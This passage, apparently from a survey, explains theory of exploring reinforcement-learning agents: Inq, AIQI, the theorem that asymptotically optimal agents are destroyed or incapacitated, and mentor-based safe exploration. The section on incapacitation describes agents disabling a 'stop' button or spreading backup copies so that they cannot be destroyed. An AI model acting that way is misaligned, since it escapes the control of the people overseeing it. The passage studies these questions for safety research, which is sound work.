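Accurate predictions lead to good choices. Write $\xi$ for Inq's current mixture of environments, $\pi^*_\mu$ for the policy that is optimal in the true environment, $\pi^*_\xi$ for the one that Inq considers best, and $\pi^\dagger$ for Inq's own policy. At a late step,

$$V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\;\approx\;V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\xi\;\le\;V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\xi\;\approx\;V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\;\approx\;V^{\pi^\dagger}_\mu .$$

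The first two approximations hold because Inq accurately predicts the results of both policies over the effective horizon. The inequality holds because Inq's estimate of the value of $\pi^*_\xi$ is at least as high as its estimate for any other policy, and the last approximation holds because Inq now rarely explores. With $\gamma=0.9$, Inq's gap is less than 0.05 if its predictions over the 44-step effective horizon are accurate to within 1 per cent of value and its probability of exploring is below 0.0002 per step.

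A Bayes-optimal agent fails at the first approximation, because its predictions become accurate only for the policy that it follows.

The proof gives no rate of convergence, but the bound on $p^{m+1}$ limits how often Inq explores. With an entropy of 10, a prior weight of one in a thousand for the true environment, and $\eta=1$, the expected number of steps on which Inq has more than a 1 per cent chance of beginning a three-step expedition is at most 3 trillion. The real number may be far smaller, but the proof guarantees nothing useful within any ordinary lifetime.

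### The bounded horizon

The proof assumes that the effective horizon never exceeds a fixed number of steps $m$. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the theorem would fail for Inq without this assumption. For each fixed $k$, Inq's error about the next $k$ steps goes to zero as its age $t$ increases, but its error about the next $t$ steps need not. For example, an error of $k/(k+t)$ goes to zero for every fixed $k$ but equals 1/2 whenever $k=t$. If the horizon grew faster than Inq learned, it would always include dynamics that Inq did not yet understand.

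They also "tenuously" suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The result for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ supports this suspicion, but it covers only deterministic policies. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean even with such weights, so any impossibility result would have to use the requirement that the gap vanish along almost every history.

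### Tests in grid-worlds

Cohen and colleagues also tested a computable approximation of Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The agents moved around square grids, each with one cell that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered it. The discount factor was 0.99, and the reported results are averages over 50 runs.

On a 10×10 grid, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well. On a 20×20 grid, Inq and BayesExp both did better than Thompson sampling, and about as well as each other. The likely reason is that the agents could plan only six steps ahead. When Thompson sampling sampled an environment in which the rewarding cell was further away than that, it moved at random, while the other two always had a reason to head for unvisited cells.

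This is a reasonable test of whether seeking information is a practical way to explore. It provides little evidence about the theorem, because the first six steps carry only about 6 per cent of the weight at $\gamma=0.99$. It also doesn't test traps, because an agent can walk back out of any cell of such a grid, so a wrong turn wastes a few steps at most. Inq's exploration probability depends only on expected information, so the formula doesn't make it less likely to try an action that might be fatal.

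### AIQI: near-optimality without a model of the environment

Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all maintain beliefs about how the environment works. Kim and Lee proved in 2026 that an agent doesn't need such beliefs. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts for each available action the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action and then continues as usual. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small constant probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

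The reward over $H$ steps is known only after $H$ steps, so AIQI cannot yet learn from its most recent actions. Kim and Lee solve this by writing past results into the history only at every $N$th step, with $N$ at least as large as $H$. They use $N$ separate predictors, one for each way of spacing these entries, so that one is always up to date.

Kim and Lee proved that for every $\varepsilon>0$, AIQI can be set so that, with probability 1, its gap eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$, or at least comes arbitrarily close to it. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is enough to predict 66 steps ahead, set $N$ to 104, round predictions down to the nearest thousandth, and explore once in 1,000 steps. No deterministic policy can match this for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, by the argument with "up" and "down". AIQI cannot reach a gap of exactly zero either, because it never stops picking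 some actions at random.

Kim and Lee first show that AIQI's predictions become accurate for its own behaviour. Because AIQI gives every action some minimum probability, it follows every short plan with at least a tiny probability, so its predictions also become accurate after any such plan. Eventually, AIQI can gain hardly anything by changing a single action and then continuing as usual. Kim and Lee then show that if no single change helps much now or during the next $L$ steps, no larger change can help much either. These single changes account for all but at most $\gamma^L$ of the gap.

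With the settings above, $L$ is 39 steps. If there are two actions, the guaranteed minimum probability of any particular plan of that length is about one in $10^{128}$. Like Inq's guarantee, this one holds only in the limit.

#### The grain of truth

AIQI needs an assumption that Inq does not. A Bayesian predictor learns reliably if its hypotheses include the truth, a condition called having a grain of truth. Inq meets this condition as long as the true environment is computable. AIQI predicts its future rewards, which depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions. Its hypotheses must therefore include a correct description of an agent that uses those same hypotheses.

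There is no reason to expect this if all the hypotheses are ordinary computable predictors, because AIQI itself is not computable. Kim and Lee use a known solution, the reflective oracle, which is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that use the oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. If AIQI's predictors can all use such an oracle, they can include a description of AIQI itself. The assumption is consistent, but it makes AIQI even more of an idealisation.

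Kim and Lee also ran a computable approximation on a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a three-card poker game and a 4×4 grid. The approximation collected more reward in a given amount of computing time than a comparable approximation of AIXI, largely because it did not have to plan. Mistakes carry no permanent penalty in any of these tasks.

#### Learning from another agent's history

By the self-optimizing theorem, if some policy can act nearly optimally from the histories that another policy produces, AIXI can too. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI lacks this property. In a simple case of their counterexample, each episode lasts two steps and gives a reward only at the end. Taking action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, and taking action 1 and then a different action gives 0. Starting with any other action gives 0.3, regardless of the second action.

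Suppose AIQI learns from the history of a careless agent. After starting with action 1, that agent repeats it only 15 per cent of the time. In that history, starting with action 1 gives an average return of 0.15, and starting with another action gives 0.3. AIQI predicts returns without modelling how they come about, so when it takes over, it prefers the other actions. An agent with a model of the environment would work out that it could take action 1 twice.

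AIQI's near-optimality theorem applies to histories that AIQI produces itself, so this problem does not last on those histories. But the example shows that a policy can become nearly optimal along its own history without the agent learning enough about the environment to act well on other histories.

### Three meanings of "identifying the optimal policy"

Cohen and colleagues ask a learner to identify the optimal policy in the limit. The definition requires only that the learner's value converge to the optimal value along the learner's own history. Its actions need not become optimal, and it need not learn what the policies it never tries would yield.

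Values and actions are closely related. With geometric discounting, let $\ell(h,a)$ be the optimal value at history $h$ minus the value of taking action $a$ there and acting perfectly afterwards. The gap is then the expected discounted sum of these losses:

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{j}\,\ell(h_{t+j},a_{t+j})\,\middle|\,h_t\right].$$

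If the gap goes to zero, the agent must stop taking any action whose loss stays above some fixed size. In the two-armed bandit with reward probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, the worse arm always loses $(1-\gamma)/3$, so the probability of pulling it must go to zero. But the agent's value can converge to the optimal value without its actions converging. If two arms are equally good, it can alternate between them forever, and if one arm is worse by an amount that shrinks to zero, it can keep pulling that arm even though it is never quite optimal.

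Learning what untried policies would yield is a much stronger achievement. Inq learns this for every plan of a fixed length, and so does BayesExp, which explores its class of environments completely. Thompson sampling generally does not, because it explores only by following policies that would be optimal in some environment it considers possible. It may therefore never learn about actions that could not be best in any of those environments.

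An agent can even be exactly optimal while it believes something false. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies an agent that faces a finite list of deterministic environments. Among the environments that fit its history, the agent assumes it is in the one that offers the highest reward, and it changes this assumption only when an observation contradicts it. Each contradiction removes at least one environment from the list, so the agent changes its assumption only finitely many times. After the last change, it gets the reward it expects, and no remaining environment, including the true one, offers more. With 10 environments and $\gamma=0.9$, its value falls short of the optimal value by more than 0.01 on at most about 460 steps.

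The agent's final assumption may still be wrong. If lever A always gives 1, and lever B gives either 1/2 or nothing, the agent pulls A forever and never learns what B gives. Sunehag and Hutter treat this as an advantage, since the agent acts optimally without needing to know. Their view seems right when the missing knowledge could not have changed what the agent should do.

For the agent that ends itself, however, the missing knowledge would have mattered. Suppose the class contains two environments. "Stop" is fatal in both, while "wait" gives 1 per step in one and 1/2 in the other. The agent initially considers them equally likely, and it stops on its first step. As before, from the second step on its gap is zero, so its value has converged and its actions are optimal. But both environments produce the same observations after "stop", so the agent always considers them equally likely. Its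 information gain is zero at every step, and it never learns what waiting would have given.

The self-ending agent that achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments, by running Inq afresh from the second step, will learn a lot, but only about the state it is in. For any fixed length, its expeditions will eventually make it confident that no plan of that length brings a reward. Its predictions will be accurate for every plan it can still follow, but those plans no longer include waiting on the first step.

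## 2020 and 2021: eventual optimality requires risking destruction

The agent that ends itself on its first step shows that strong asymptotic optimality permits disaster. When the class contains all computable environments, the definition also comes close to requiring it. Leike pointed out in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because any of them might contain hidden treasure. He concluded, in wording suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, that "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

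An agent that cannot leave the first trap never reaches the second, so the remark about every trap cannot be literally true. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proved a more precise version.

### Why the agent cannot keep waiting

Two environments are enough to show the problem. In both, "wait" gives a reward of 0.9. In the first, "stop" is fatal, and the reward is 0 from then on. In the second, "stop" uncovers a treasure, and the reward is 1 from then on.

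In the treasure environment, an agent that waited forever would have a value approaching 0.9 while the optimal value stayed at 1, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must stop at some point with probability 1. Until it stops, the two environments give it the same observations and rewards, so it acts the same way in both. It therefore also stops with probability 1 in the environment where stopping is fatal.

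In the heaven-and-hell pair, the agent had to gamble on its first step. Here it can safely get nine tenths of the highest possible reward, but an agent that always takes this safe option does not meet the definition.

The agent can still put off the risk. Suppose that at each step $t$ from the second onwards, it stops with probability $1/t$. Its chance of surviving the first $n$ steps is $1/n$, so it is certain to stop eventually, although its average survival time is infinite. If the probability is $1/t^2$ instead, the agent has a 1 in 2 chance of never stopping, and in the treasure environment that means never finding the treasure. It therefore fails the definition there.

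One try is enough to learn what "stop" does in this small class, but no number of tries is enough in the class of all computable environments, because an action that has done nothing a thousand times might bring treasure on the next try.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to any event, meaning any condition on the agent's whole infinite history, such as "the agent takes 'stop' at some point". An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to cause it. More exactly, there must be a computable deterministic policy, a kind of situation, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon>0$ such that:

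- the situation arises infinitely often, and a program can recognise it from the history;
- whenever it arises, following the policy for the next $k$ steps would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

If no such combination exists, the event becomes inaccessible. For an agent that always waits in the fatal environment, destruction is accessible infinitely often. In this combination, the policy is to stop, the situation is that the agent has not stopped yet, $k$ is 1, and $\varepsilon$ can be any probability below 1.

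The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that the value in the true environment does not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1, its maximum. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, a reward of 1 on nine steps out of every ten and 0 on the tenth gives a value that never rises above about 0.94.

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any given event will, with probability 1, happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", the paper's term for an agent to which destruction has become inaccessible.

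### The Try Everything lemma

The proof depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Try Everything lemma. The lemma applies to any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, any situation $C$ that a program can recognise, and any number of steps $m$. If $C$ arises infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow $\pi$ for $m$ steps in a row, starting from $C$.

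The case $m=1$ contains the main idea. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and say the agent makes a try when it takes the action $\pi$ recommends in situation $C$. Suppose the lemma is false. Then for some number $n$, there is a positive probability that $C$ arises infinitely often but the agent makes exactly $n-1$ tries. A contradiction follows in five steps.

1. Imagine an environment $\nu$ that is identical to $\mu$ until the agent makes its $n$th try, and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. A program can compute $\nu$ from programs for $\mu$, $\pi$ and $C$ and the number $n$, so $\nu$ belongs to the class.
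2. On the histories in question the $n$th try never comes, so $\nu$ produces them with the same probability as $\mu$.
3. After the last try, one more would bring the maximum reward forever in $\nu$. Whenever $C$ arises, the optimal value in $\nu$ is therefore 1.
4. The agent's own value in $\nu$ is lower. On these histories, the probability that the agent will ever make another try goes to zero, so its value in $\nu$ approaches its value in $\mu$. By the No Heaven assumption, that value eventually stays below some number less than 1.
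5. The gap in $\nu$ therefore returns to at least some fixed size infinitely often, with positive probability. The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal in $\nu$, which contradicts the starting assumption.

For instance, if waiting gives 0.9, an agent that will never again try "stop" has a permanent gap of about 0.1 in the imagined environment.

The argument extends to longer runs. Suppose the agent completes two steps of $\pi$ from $C$ only finitely often. By the first case, it takes the first step infinitely often, so it is infinitely often one action away from completing the run again. In some imagined environment, completing the run again would lead to heaven, so the same argument shows that the agent cannot avoid that action every time. Three-step runs follow from two-step runs in the same way, and so on.

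The theorem is now a short step away. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, the agent will follow the destructive policy for $k$ steps infinitely often. Some of these runs may overlap, but infinitely many do not. Each has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, so the probability of surviving $N$ of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N ,$$

which goes to zero as $N$ grows. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the chance of surviving 10,000 runs is about 1 in 22,000. An agent might try to abandon the runs that are going badly. But if a program can recognise those moments, they are a situation of their own, and by the lemma the agent will sometimes carry on from there too.

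Theorists already knew that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in ergodic processes fall into traps in environments that have them. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

Under the theorem, destruction is certain if it remains accessible, but it can come arbitrarily late. The definition ignores any finite period, so an agent can wait safely for a billion steps before it begins to explore.

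### What incapacitation covers

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Either definition could be too broad or too narrow. For example, an agent might set up a copy of itself on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards, and on some views of personal identity it would have survived.

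They chose the word "incapacitated" with advanced agents in mind. An agent that acts in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself, so they argue that it would have to lose a huge amount of capacity to have no such way left. They mention psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen can give a patient a way to do it. The argument doesn't extend to a chess program, which has lost nothing if it cannot destroy itself.

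The formal definition covers much milder cases, though. If someone removes the "stop" button at step 1,000, an agent that has not pressed it by then counts as incapacitated, although it still collects 0.9 per step. An agent that keeps making backup copies of itself also counts as incapacitated. Destroying all the copies would take ever more steps, so no fixed $k$ is large enough, and destruction becomes inaccessible because the agent has grown more secure.

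An agent can make itself safe in this way and remain strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose a third action, "discard", permanently disables the "stop" button. For any first action, there is a strongly asymptotically optimal policy that begins with it, so one such policy begins by discarding the button. If the button would have brought treasure, the agent has lost it for good, but this loss does not count against optimality under the definition, and neither does the loss from a fatal first step.

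So "destroyed or incapacitated" is less bleak than it sounds where dangers can be removed. The theorem is most worrying where a fatal option always remains within reach, because the agent is then certain to take it.

### The weak version

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. They say a situation occurs regularly if, in the long run, the share of steps on which it occurs stays above some positive number. An event is regularly accessible if the situation in the earlier definition occurs regularly, not just infinitely often. Under the No Heaven assumption, with probability 1, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

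The proof is nearly the same, except that in the imagined environment a gap of fixed size recurs on a positive share of all steps, so the average gap does not go to zero.

The strong and weak versions differ when a danger becomes rarer over time. Suppose a door opens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and going through it is fatal. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will eventually go through it, but the weak theorem does not imply that a weakly asymptotically optimal agent will. If the door led to treasure, an agent that refused to go through would fall noticeably short of optimal value only shortly before and during each opening. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is fewer than 50 steps per opening, or fewer than 1,000 of the first million steps. The share of such steps keeps falling after that.

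### How far the assumptions can be relaxed

The No Heaven assumption excludes the original environment with "wait" and "stop", where waiting gives a reward of 1. No untried action can improve on that, so the imagined environment no longer produces a gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that designers could use this exception by deciding to give an agent nearly the maximum reward forever and building it to recognise that decision. The agent could then stop exploring, but that would amount to freezing its policy.

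The exception does not necessarily help existing agents. According to the paper, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all explore in a way that satisfies the Try Everything lemma, whether or not heaven is accessible.

The other main assumption is that the class of environments is broad. For any environment in the class and any policy, the class must also contain a version of that environment in which trying the policy once more leads to heaven. The class of all computable environments has this property, but most smaller classes do not. Whether a smaller class protects the agent depends on which environments it leaves out.

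The usual assumption of ergodicity removes the danger by excluding traps. Cohen and colleagues warn that this assumption is riskier than most simplifications, because an algorithm that relies on every mistake being reversible may fail catastrophically when one is not. By comparison, an algorithm designed for Gaussian noise usually does only slightly worse when the real noise has a different distribution.

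Leaving out environments that change over time helps only with small risks. If the odds never change, a limited number of tries can show roughly what an action does. If an action carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, an agent could try it 100 times and have a 99 per cent chance of surviving. But a fixed environment does not protect the agent from an action that is certain to be fatal. The two environments with the unknown "stop" button never change, and the agent still has to press the button.

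Waiting is acceptable only if the class leaves out the treasure. If the designers know that no reward can exceed 0.9, an agent that collects 0.9 per step is already optimal. This knowledge has to come from outside the agent, because the agent cannot get it by waiting.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that people do not need such exhaustive exploration because they know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. One of the authors replied that people are only fairly sure of this. The author added that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, we must still either destroy ourselves or forgo some knowledge and perhaps a better policy.

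The objection is a good one against the particular environments in the proof, which change without warning after an arbitrary number of tries. The reply, that the dilemma does not depend on those environments, is also right. The paper gives an example from one author's childhood, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity. The question arises without any change in the laws of physics, and the only direct test could be fatal.

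### How long AIQI would survive

AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards and sometimes acts at random, gives an idea of the time scale. Kim and Lee's settings let it explore at a rate of up to 0.001 while guaranteeing a long-run gap of at most 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$. When it explores, it chooses evenly among its actions, so at the maximum rate with two actions, it takes each with probability at least 0.0005 at every step.

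The following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose AIQI explores at a rate of 0.001, one action is always fatal, and the other gives a reward of 0.9. The agent survives for at most 2,000 steps on average. It has at best an even chance of surviving 1,386 steps, and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

Its value looks excellent all the same. Once the agent has settled on the safe action, it takes the fatal one with probability $p=0.0005$ per step, and its gap is

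$$\frac{0.9\,p}{1-\gamma+\gamma p}\approx 0.0045 .$$

This gap is less than a twentieth of the permitted 0.1. It is small because the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, and the agent has only about a 2 per cent chance of dying in that time. Over a million steps, an agent that always took the safe action would collect 900,000 units of reward, while AIQI would collect fewer than 1,800 on average.

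A longer horizon extends the agent's survival only in proportion, because the permitted rate of exploration is proportional to $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ that rate is ten times lower, so an agent exploring at it survives for up to 20,000 steps on average, but its horizon is also ten times as long. AIQI could explore less than the theorem permits, but it must explore at some fixed positive rate, so in this environment it is certain to die eventually.

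In this case, the definition does not require the agent to take the risk. Rewards never exceed 1, so an agent that always takes the safe action is within 0.1 of the optimal value whatever the other action does. AIQI takes the risk because it explores all its actions at the same rate, however dangerous they are.

### A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects to gain by it, so it can avoid this fate. As Orseau's theorem shows, it may stop exploring for good. Cohen and colleagues give an example much like the earlier machine whose second lever may improve, again with $\gamma=0.9$. Action 0 always gives 1/2, and action 1 gives nothing before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 never improving, and

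$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to each possible step $i$, counting from 0. The probability that action 1 is good from the start is therefore 1/4.

If the agent never explores, its value is 0.5. If it tries action 1 once at the start, and returns to action 0 when that fails, its expected value is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot 0.9\cdot\tfrac12=0.5875 ,$$

so it should explore early in its life. But suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every improvement up to that step, and the probability that there is nothing to find rises to 102/103. Even if every remaining possibility would give the agent the full value of 1, another try would be worth at most

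$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.455 .$$

This is less than the 0.5 it can get from action 0, so it never tries action 1 again. A failed try at step 9 would already be enough to end its exploration.

In this example, a failed try loses only one step's reward, but the agent has far more reason to hold back when a try may be fatal. With the unknown "stop" button and a reward of 0.9 for waiting, a Bayes-optimal agent presses the button only if it considers treasure more than 90 per cent likely. If it considers treasure 1 per cent likely, it waits forever and collects 0.9 per step in both environments. Cohen and colleagues accept that AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and they call this reasonable given their theorem.

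They conclude, however, that artificial agents may need something like parents. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. By adulthood, the child should know enough to tell which unknown risks to avoid.

In the online discussion, another reader asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. The author answered that the simplest version of parenting already includes a Bayes-optimal agent, with parents to help it. How much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. The author agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no assurance that the balance would be right. If parents can guide the agent towards situations where the trade-off is less severe,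 it makes sense to use them.

The dogmatic prior, which can make a Bayes-optimal agent stop on its first step, supports this answer.

A third participant thought some exploration could still be safe. People try unfamiliar foods without knowing whether they will like them, but they are confident that the food will not kill them. An agent with a good model of its environment could likewise explore only where it was sure that nothing irreversible would happen. It would have to give up asymptotic optimality in the class of all computable environments, and it would need a reliable way to tell which untried actions might be fatal, since it could not safely learn this by trying them.

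## 2019 to 2026: guarantees of doing as well as a mentor

An agent that can ask for help does not have to discover dangers by trying them. Since 2019, several theorists have studied agents that can let a mentor choose their actions, where the mentor is a trusted policy, such as a human's. Most of them don't require the agent to be optimal, only to do at least as well as the mentor and to need the mentor less and less often.

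An agent that ends itself on the first step can still satisfy a guarantee of this kind. Suppose "wait" gives a reward of 1 per step, "stop" is fatal, and the mentor always waits. An agent that stops on its first step satisfies the guarantee if the guarantee compares agent and mentor only from the agent's current situation, but violates it if the comparison starts at the first step.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

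In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) considered an agent that knows it is in one of $N$ Markov decision processes, all with the same finite sets of states and actions. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to a mentor. When it delegates, the mentor acts and the agent sees what the mentor did.

The mentor must meet two conditions in every state. It must never take an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. It must also have a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long run. Since $\varepsilon$ can be small, a mentor that picks at random among the safe actions may qualify.

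Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both an environment and how the mentor behaves in it. At regular intervals, the agent samples a hypothesis according to its beliefs and starts following the policy that is optimal under it. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action in that state under every remaining hypothesis. If not, it delegates to the mentor. Because the mentor takes only safe actions, every action that passes the check is safe, unless the agent has discarded the true hypothesis.

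In the heaven-and-hell pair, the agent needs to delegate only once. The mentor would take only $\beta$ in $\mu_1$ and only $\alpha$ in $\mu_2$, so neither action passes the check and the agent delegates. The mentor's action then leads to heaven, so the agent's regret is zero in both environments.

The agent takes longer to learn whether the "stop" button brings death or treasure. The mentor has to press it with a probability above $\varepsilon$ if it brings treasure, and never presses it if it is fatal, so treasure becomes less likely each time the mentor declines to press. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and even odds at the start, 44 delegations without a press bring the probability of treasure below 1 per cent. The agent avoids the dilemma because the mentor already knows what the button does.

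Kosoy measures regret from the initial state, as the discounted reward lost compared with the optimal policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. For discount factors close enough to 1, the agent's regret in each of the $N$ environments is less than

$$C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\Xi$ grows with the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and the cost of reversible mistakes. The bound goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because learning then takes up a smaller share of the reward that counts. If the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows by a factor of 10,000, the bound falls to a tenth, and the number of delegations grows about tenfold.

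The agent that stops at once violates this guarantee because its regret is close to 1 however long the horizon is. An agent that always delegates can violate it too. In a bandit, where every arm is safe, a mentor that pulls arms at random meets both conditions, but copying it forever would keep the regret high. Kosoy's agent has to become nearly optimal even though its mentor may be far from optimal.

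The guarantee holds only for a very small class of environments, and learning is very slow. $\Xi$ grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, so with 100 hypotheses it exceeds 1,000. If $C$ is 1, the theorem then guarantees a regret below 0.1 only for horizons longer than $10^{16}$ steps. The designer also has to tune the algorithm to one discount factor in advance.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds in all computable environments and does not doom the agent. Their agent, Mentee, is a variant of Inq that leaves exploration to the mentor. As with Inq, the probability of exploring rises with the expected information gain. For Mentee, this gain is what it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy from stretches of various lengths under the mentor's control. When it is not exploring, Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal action.

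If the effective horizon is bounded, the probability of deferring goes to zero with probability 1. Mentee's performance also satisfies

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left(V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_t)\right)\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1},$$

where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^m$ the mentor's. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, Mentee's predictions eventually become accurate both for its own policy and for the mentor's. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would notice and switch.

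Both values are evaluated at Mentee's own history. They are both 0 after "stop", so an agent that stops on its first step and never defers satisfies both theorems. Mentee's guarantee therefore has the same flaw as strong asymptotic optimality. Mentee is protected because a trusted policy does the exploring, but the guarantee does not measure that protection.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they promise safe exploration but not safety overall, because Mentee might still destroy itself on a step when it acts on its own beliefs. This can happen with the unknown "stop" button when waiting gives a reward of 0.9. Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it never takes the mentor's avoidance of the button as evidence of danger. If its prior probability of treasure is above 90 per cent, it will press the button as soon as it acts for itself. Kosoy's agent does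 learn from this avoidance, because its hypotheses link the mentor's behaviour to the environment.

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10×10 grid with traps. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Equally common cells gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, but they lay at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor. It also collected more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

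The result shows that a weak mentor can be very useful, but the comparison was uneven because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were. Mentee's prior also gave any unvisited cell a 1 in 4 chance of being a trap. With a penalty of −30 per step, that alone gave it a strong reason to avoid cells the mentor had not shown it. A more optimistic prior would have made the test harder.

### Pessimism as a safeguard

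Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to make the agent's own choices safe as well. Their agent selects its models of the world from most to least probable until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst case is 0 whatever it does. The true rewards must always exceed some positive minimum, so that the agent never receives a reward of 0, even though its worst case can be 0.

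The theorem about reward is like the one for Mentee. In the limit, the agent's value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same history, and the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. An agent that ends itself on the first step also satisfies this, at least if we score death as the lowest permitted reward.

A separate theorem covers the agent's whole life. Take any event that a program can recognise within a set amount of time and memory, such as "the agent has taken 'stop'". With probability at least

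$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent is never the first to cause the event. Either the mentor causes it first, or it never happens. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the relative weight of a rival model in which the event brings a reward of 0 forever.

The rival model makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, so the agent's experience is never evidence against it. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the rival among its models, and every action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses another action or defers to the mentor. For example, if $w(\mu)$ is 0.001 and $c_E$ is 0.01, $\beta$ must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the probability of failure below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that starting with a period of mentor-led steps would raise the weight of the true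 environment, so $\beta$ could be lower.

The agent that stops on its first step violates this theorem, because it causes an unprecedented event without the mentor. But the theorem does not require an agent to earn any reward, so an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing, provided that doing nothing has a precedent. The theorem also stops protecting against an event once the mentor has caused it, even if the event was harmless then and would be fatal later.

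Even an extremely pessimistic agent does not simply copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. With probability 1, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

### Scoring the chance of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, made survival itself the score. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ on input $x_t$ avoids a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of getting through every round, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

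$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The aim is for both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to go to zero as $T$ grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, since nobody observes the probability of an accident that did not happen.

The agent also benefits from what the paper calls local generalization. If the mentor's action was right for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar input, and the difference in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. Even so, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of rounds has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, which means it almost certainly doesn't survive even though the mentor is certain to.

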